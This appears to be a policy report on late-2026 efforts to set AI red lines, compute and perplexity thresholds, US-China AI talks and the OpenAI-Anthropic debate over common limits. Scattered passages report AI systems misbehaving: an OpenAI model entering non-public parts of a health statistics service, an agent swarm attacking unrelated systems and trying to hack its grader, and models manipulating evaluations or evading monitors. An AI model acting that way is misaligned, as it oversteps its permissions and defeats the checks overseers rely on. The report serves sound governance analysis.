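The most prominent request for firm limits came from people outside government. In September 2025 Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) at a high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. The call had more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates, two former heads of state, and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The employees signed as individuals, so their signatures did not commit their companies.

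Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) quotes the signatories' call for "clear and verifiable red lines". They asked governments to agree on these lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". A line is verifiable only if an inspector can tell when somebody has crossed it, so the campaign was in effect asking for thresholds.

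However, the letter left governments to decide where the lines should be. The organisers argued that separate national rules could not manage a technology that crosses borders, which is a reason for governments to choose the lines together. Leaving the lines open also made it easier to recruit people with different fears, such as engineered pandemics and mass unemployment, both of which the letter mentions. A government could forbid a model that helps people make a pathogen, but it is hard to see which single model it should forbid to prevent unemployment.

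The campaign's examples of possible red lines include AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that copy themselves without permission. These red lines would need very different amounts of further negotiation. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons concerns how a state uses the technology, so it can apply to every model, whatever its abilities. A ban on self-copying needs a test, and negotiators would have to decide whether a model fails if it copies itself once in a laboratory with the security switched off, or only if it can survive on the open internet while people try to remove it.

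Marcus, who signed the letter, wrote in *AI red lines* that he could not fully endorse its use of the word "soon" and disagreed with some of its account of current models. He signed anyway because he thought that people had done too little about the risks. Sunstein described this kind of agreement, in which people support the same text for different reasons. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of agreement on thresholds, since someone who thinks dangerous abilities are distant may want a different line from someone who expects them next year.

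By early December 2026, with less than four weeks left before the deadline, governments had announced no such agreement.

### When treaty advocates name a figure

Advocates of a treaty to prevent catastrophe from frontier AI share a much more specific aim than the signatories of a general declaration, but the compute limits they propose are still far apart. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals that describe enforcement or verification in detail. Four leave the compute limit open because they concentrate on how to check compliance. The table gives the limits in the other four, all from 2025.

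| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing starts at | Ban on training starts at |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | 10^24 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | 10^25 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (licensing) | 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP (licensing) | 10^27 FLOP |

The highest ban starts at a thousand times the compute of the lowest. At the growth rates Kumar and Manning estimated, the largest training runs take between four and five years to grow that much. A ban at 10^24 would rule out any new model as large as the roughly 30 that Kumar and Manning counted above 10^25 in April 2025, while a ban at 10^27 would permit models trained with up to ten times the compute at which American state laws begin to apply.

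Much of this range arises because the numbers serve different purposes. Scher and colleagues want to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by stopping large training runs altogether. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would allow training under licence between 10^25 and 10^27 and ban only larger runs. Three of the four proposals first restrict training at 10^25, which is also the EU's figure, while the proposal by Scher and colleagues starts lower.

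Different purposes don't explain all of the gap, though. Scher et al. and Al Ramiah et al. would ban a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while Miotti et al. and Aguirre would let a regulator approve it. The two sides seem to disagree about whether any regulator could tell which models of that size are safe, and changing the units of the thresholds wouldn't resolve that.

How long a limit has to last may also matter, because a fixed compute limit allows more capable models as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, then after a little more than six years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^27 FLOP today. Someone who doubts that governments would keep lowering a limit therefore has a reason to start with a very low one.

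But a low limit is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders can usually find a site with about 10,000 H100s (a widely used AI chip) if nobody is hiding it, but that smaller sites are much harder to find. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, a hidden site with 1,000 of them could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month but would need almost 80 years to reach 10^27. Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, and a cluster that size would take about five years to reach 10^24. A negotiator therefore could not sensibly accept their low limit without their strict monitoring, or the monitoring without the limit.

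Proposals that set the same training limit can also differ in strictness. Miotti et al. and Aguirre both propose banning training above 10^27 FLOP, but Miotti et al. would cap a computing system's speed at 10^19 FLOP per second and Aguirre at 10^20. At the maximum permitted speed, a developer would reach the training limit after about three years under the first proposal and less than four months under the second.

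Four groups of advocates wrote these proposals without having to bargain with one another, and they might compromise quickly in a real negotiation. But the proposals show that even people who want the same kind of treaty, and who have all chosen compute as the measure, still have to settle what the treaty should allow.

### The talks between the United States and China

A treaty would mean little without the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing, they began to build institutions for dealing with shared vulnerabilities, according to a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited that meeting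 with making the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic.

On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States kept its chip export controls out of the discussion. Less than a week later, at the second meeting, in Washington, the two countries' leaders agreed to create the alert channel and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought such steps could stop problems from escalating.

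The American and Chinese governments used different names for the technology. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, and the American version announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" while the Chinese version announces an "AI Dialogue". The texts differ only in details like this. The difference in names is probably just branding, since the Trump administration uses the new term as a synonym for AI. It would matter only if one side came to think that the channel covered only the most advanced systems while the other thought that it covered all AI systems.

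More seriously, the governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. As of 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public account of who would staff the channel, which incidents either side must report, or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

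In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington might have considered the event too minor to report, while Beijing might have regarded it as exactly what the channel was for, and the public terms would not have settled the disagreement.

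Before the third meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's summary of the dialogue did not include such an exchange, according to EconoTimes. Sharing methods would help prepare for a common threshold, because the same model can pass one country's test and fail another's. But governments that use the same test can still set different passing scores.

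After the meeting, Bessent announced an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that they should be involved in every "major military operation". A drone that chose a single target by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement resembles a red line, but "major" and "involved" still need definitions, and the public account comes from only one side.

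### Warning signs without trust

The United States and China may not need common principles to agree on AI safety measures. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a framework based on broad principles would fail because the governments disagree about privacy, censorship, military use and the values AI should serve. However, neither would benefit from losing control of a system that can copy itself, evade oversight or help someone cause a biological catastrophe. Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the international body that sets standards against money laundering, thinks they should agree on early warning signs and how to respond to them.

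The possible signs include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and unusual increases in computing power. If these showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but thinks it is enough to make cheating so easy to detect and so harmful to the cheater that each side prefers to comply.

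Unlike most declarations, this proposal has the structure of a threshold because it pairs a condition with an action. But its conditions depend on words such as "rapid" and "unusual". One of these signs has already proved hard to measure. Anthropic and a well-informed outsider disagreed about whether the company's research had sped up enough to cross the threshold it had set for itself. Two rival governments would find this harder, because they would have less access to each other's data and more reason to distrust it.

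There is plenty of evidence for the opposing view, which is stated in the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). At the time of the September agreement, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. After the meeting, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

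The two views are compatible to some extent, because rivals can share a warning system while they compete. Bessent argued that competition would not affect the military agreement. But the steps taken so far have required little sacrifice, which is a problem for Wagman's proposal. A pause would slow down both countries' companies, which an alert channel does not do, and Downs and colleagues' work on treaties suggests that willingness to set up a channel does little to predict whether a government would accept a pause. An agreement that made one of the governments delay something it wanted to build would be better evidence of willingness to pause.

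By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue, an alert channel and, according to Bessent, human involvement in military decisions. They had not published any threshold for capability, compute or risk that would oblige either to send an alert or pause development. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

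## The 2026 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic over a common limit

AI companies can also look for a common limit without waiting for governments, as senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic did in public between September and December 2026. The companies compete directly, but they stated much the same aim, which was to keep AI progress within what people can oversee. They then had to say what to measure, where to set the limit and what a company should do when it reaches it.

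### From a call to slow down to a proposed measure

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began the exchange in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

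Amodei's plan had three parts. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first part immediately. Amodei wrote that some coordination between companies was legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

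On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, summarised the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Each company would adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

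Both companies published again on 30 November. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up.

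Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own measurements, explained why he thought they made a poor limit, and suggested others.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Keep people in control of the future | Avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight |
| What to measure | Perplexity, alongside other measurements | Overall capability, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research |
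| Figure adopted | None for the common limit | A 14-day wait, for Anthropic only |
| Condition for going on | Adequate safeguards, understanding and monitoring | For the wait, the end of the 14 days |
| Checking | Each company makes its own commitment | Outside evaluators work inside each company |

The companies' aims are close but not identical. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that reliably does what people intend, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. That is a reason to limit how capable any model becomes, however well it behaves. Amodei and Kaplan are more concerned that AI will improve faster than researchers can make it safe, in which case a company can continue once it has taken enough time to make its models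 safe. This difference may explain some of the disagreement over what to measure. It is not very large, though, because better understanding and monitoring, Pachocki's condition for continuing, would also serve Anthropic's aims.

### What pretraining loss is and why OpenAI favours it

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, the model repeatedly estimates how likely each possible token is to come next in a piece of text. Researchers then test it on text it did not see in training. If it gives the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its overall loss is the average over all the tokens.

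Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the correct tokens in a three-token test. The three losses are about 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this average, or about 2.2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing each time between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A lower loss is better, so a model crosses a limit on loss by falling below it.

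OpenAI measures loss, which it also calls log-perplexity, on internal source code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists values starting at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026) notes that Pachocki associates this value with the fluent conversation of the first ChatGPT. GPT-4 reached about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he did not present that range as the point where companies should stop.

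Pachocki favours loss because he thinks most of modern AI's abilities come from this one process. Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, since a program that can guess most of what comes next can store the text in less space. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the same code would take up about 23 per cent less space with the better model. In his view, other techniques mostly draw on the intelligence that a model gains by compressing better, so a regulator who tracks compression is tracking the main cause of progress.

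Loss also has practical advantages over the alternatives. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Unlike training compute, it also reflects better algorithms, which matters more now than when governments chose compute for their laws. On 4 December, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, with less than 10^26 FLOP (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). If that figure includes reinforcement learning, these models fall outside the definition of a frontier model in California's law.

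Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models that OpenAI had disclosed and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months, compared with more than two and a half years at the older rate. If negotiators spent a year choosing a figure, the leading models could pass it before they finished.

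That estimate may not be reliable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the trend is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but thinks it is possible. Pachocki also concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, does not lower perplexity, so the measure misses whatever a model gains by reasoning for longer.

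### Two limits that stop different models

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He mainly objects that it does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, and he supports this with OpenAI's own models. The table gives each model's loss and its score on Anthropic's version of the benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index. The last two columns apply invented limits, one that stops any model with a loss below 0.88 and one that stops any model that scores above 140.

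| Model | Loss | Capability score | Loss limit of 0.88 | Score limit of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Stopped |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Stopped |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Stopped | Allowed |

The two limits lead to opposite decisions on three of the four models. The loss limit stops GPT-4.5 but allows the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Two companies could therefore both keep a promise to stop at "the limit" and still stop different models.

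These examples come from a period that favors Kaplan's argument. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all the progress came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A limit on loss would have done little to slow OpenAI then. But pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, with a very large gain between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so a loss limit might slow the company now.

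Kaplan also thinks a loss limit could make AI development less safe, because companies would have a reason to pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which can bring its own alignment problems. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that companies could use the time gained to find better training methods. But a limit on capability scores has a similar weakness, because a company could keep its score down by neglecting the skills that the benchmarks test while improving others, such as AI research.

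Kaplan's argument against relying on loss alone leaves much of Pachocki's proposal unaffected because, as Kaplan himself says, the common limits would be based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan also accepts that loss tends to set a minimum for how capable a model is, though not a maximum. Low loss is therefore a reasonable warning sign, even though a model with high loss may still be very capable. A rule that stopped a model if it crossed either limit in the table would stop o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 and allow only GPT-4o. Both companies could accept a rule of that form, but they would still have to choose the two figures.

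### Why the companies' figures are not comparable

Each company measures loss on its own code, so Kaplan says outsiders can compare only how the two trends change, not their levels. If OpenAI and Anthropic both reported a loss of 0.75, nobody could tell which had the better model.

The way a model divides text into tokens also affects the result. Suppose two equally good models read the same file and each has a total loss of 80. If one divides the file into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. A limit of 0.90 would stop the first model and allow the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this problem, but Anthropic also warns that companies can change their figures by changing how they train models and format the test, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

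A common test would need a text that no company had used in training, because a model can score well on a passage it has memorised. Outside evaluators could keep such a text secret and run the test themselves. Companies could instead promise to slow down when their own loss fell by an agreed percentage, which would not require a shared test. But loss falls at different rates on different kinds of text, so the same percentage could represent different amounts of progress.

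Mowshowitz thinks the lack of comparable figures is acceptable at first, because the most important information is how one company's models compare with each other. Those comparisons are enough to show that a company's progress is speeding up, but not to enforce a common limit.

### Anthropic's waiting period

Under Anthropic's other proposal, companies would wait a set number of days after training a new internal model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. This avoids the problem of measuring how capable a model is. Amodei wants a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a version of it. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

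The wait would delay research by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the old model makes research *a* times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it *b* times as fast, a wait of *w* days delays progress by *w* × (1 − *a*/*b*) days. The speeds in this table are invented.

| Old model's speed-up | New model's speed-up | Length of wait | Delay to research |
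|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 14 days | 2.8 days |
| 2 times | 10 times | 14 days | 11.2 days |
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 60 days | 12 days |

A waiting period is therefore a small burden when a new model is only slightly better than the last. The burden is greatest when the new model is much better, which is also when evaluators have the most to check. It also grows as companies build new models more quickly, because two weeks is a small part of a six-month cycle but a large part of a one-month cycle.

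However, the waiting period does not limit how capable a model can become. Pachocki's proposal would require a company that could not monitor its models well enough to stay below the limit, possibly for years. With only a waiting period, the company could continue after the 14 days even if evaluators had found serious problems. Stopping it would require other rules, such as the safety standards that Amodei also wants.

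Evaluators inside a company could check whether it observed a waiting period by using records of when training ended and who used the model. They would still need to know what counts as AI research. For example, if an engineer asks the new model to fix a bug in software that runs both a service for customers and the next training run, it is unclear whether the company has broken the rule.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) face the same problem with a third kind of limit, a cap on the compute that companies spend on improving AI capabilities. They want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that still works when companies relabel their projects. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet both requirements, but it would restrict safety research and customers' access to models.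 They therefore exclude some activities but count doubtful cases, because wrongly exempting a project that speeds up AI is worse than wrongly counting one that doesn't.

### How far the agreement went

By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that companies should coordinate to keep people in control. Both also wanted to continue building more capable AI. Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and OpenAI thought continuing was imperative. Both had published measurements that AI companies rarely disclose, and Kaplan said he was eager to work on shared measures.

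On 30 November, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but had not named a concrete alternative to perplexity, and he called on it to publish its own figures. Four days later, Kaplan named an alternative and published Anthropic's figures. Sharing data goes further than declaring principles because outsiders can now check part of Kaplan's argument against OpenAI's data.

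The companies did not agree on what should trigger a slowdown, and neither proposed a figure at which both would have to act. Kaplan would track a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR and Anthropic had already found it hard to reach a firm conclusion about the last of these. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists somewhat different measures, namely how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Each of these could inform a threshold, but a company can report all of them without promising to act when they change.

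Enforcement is also unsettled. Amodei and Kaplan rely on evaluators inside the companies, who could report a broken promise but not punish it. Altman pointed out that AI companies had agreed to establish standards and best practices under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and said that discussing perplexity could further those goals. According to Amodei, the accord also advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. Best practices may help the companies choose a measure, but no company could be sure that the others would stop without something closer to Amodei's proposed law.

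It is not clear what limit Google DeepMind would accept. Mowshowitz called on Google and other leading companies, as well as Anthropic, to publish their loss figures. Google's answer matters to OpenAI and Anthropic because their safety frameworks let them take rivals' behaviour into account. A limit that covered only those two companies would leave a strong competitor outside it.

### Commercial motives

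Critics doubted that companies should design their own limits. When Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. After Amodei's September essay, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objected to leaving the industry to regulate itself. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Landymore joked about Altman's fears that AI was moving too fast, given that Altman runs one of the largest companies building it.

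A company in the lead can gain from a common limit that keeps its rivals behind it. This could explain why Anthropic wants one, though the heads of two rival developers, Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably to the September essay. Commercial interest explains some of the companies' other decisions less well. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures showed competitors more clearly where the company stood. Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Unlike a shared limit, a delay by one company gives its rivals time to catch up. But six weeks is short, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay would have happened anyway.

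In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects more to Anthropic's strategy than to its motives. Amodei believes a leading company can get others to adopt better safety practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers even the best of these practices inadequate, so he thinks spreading them does not justify racing. He agrees with Amodei that federal rules should be a minimum which states can exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm even when they comply. Liability would give companies a reason to be careful even if they never agreed on a limit, though neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz thinks it would be enough by itself.
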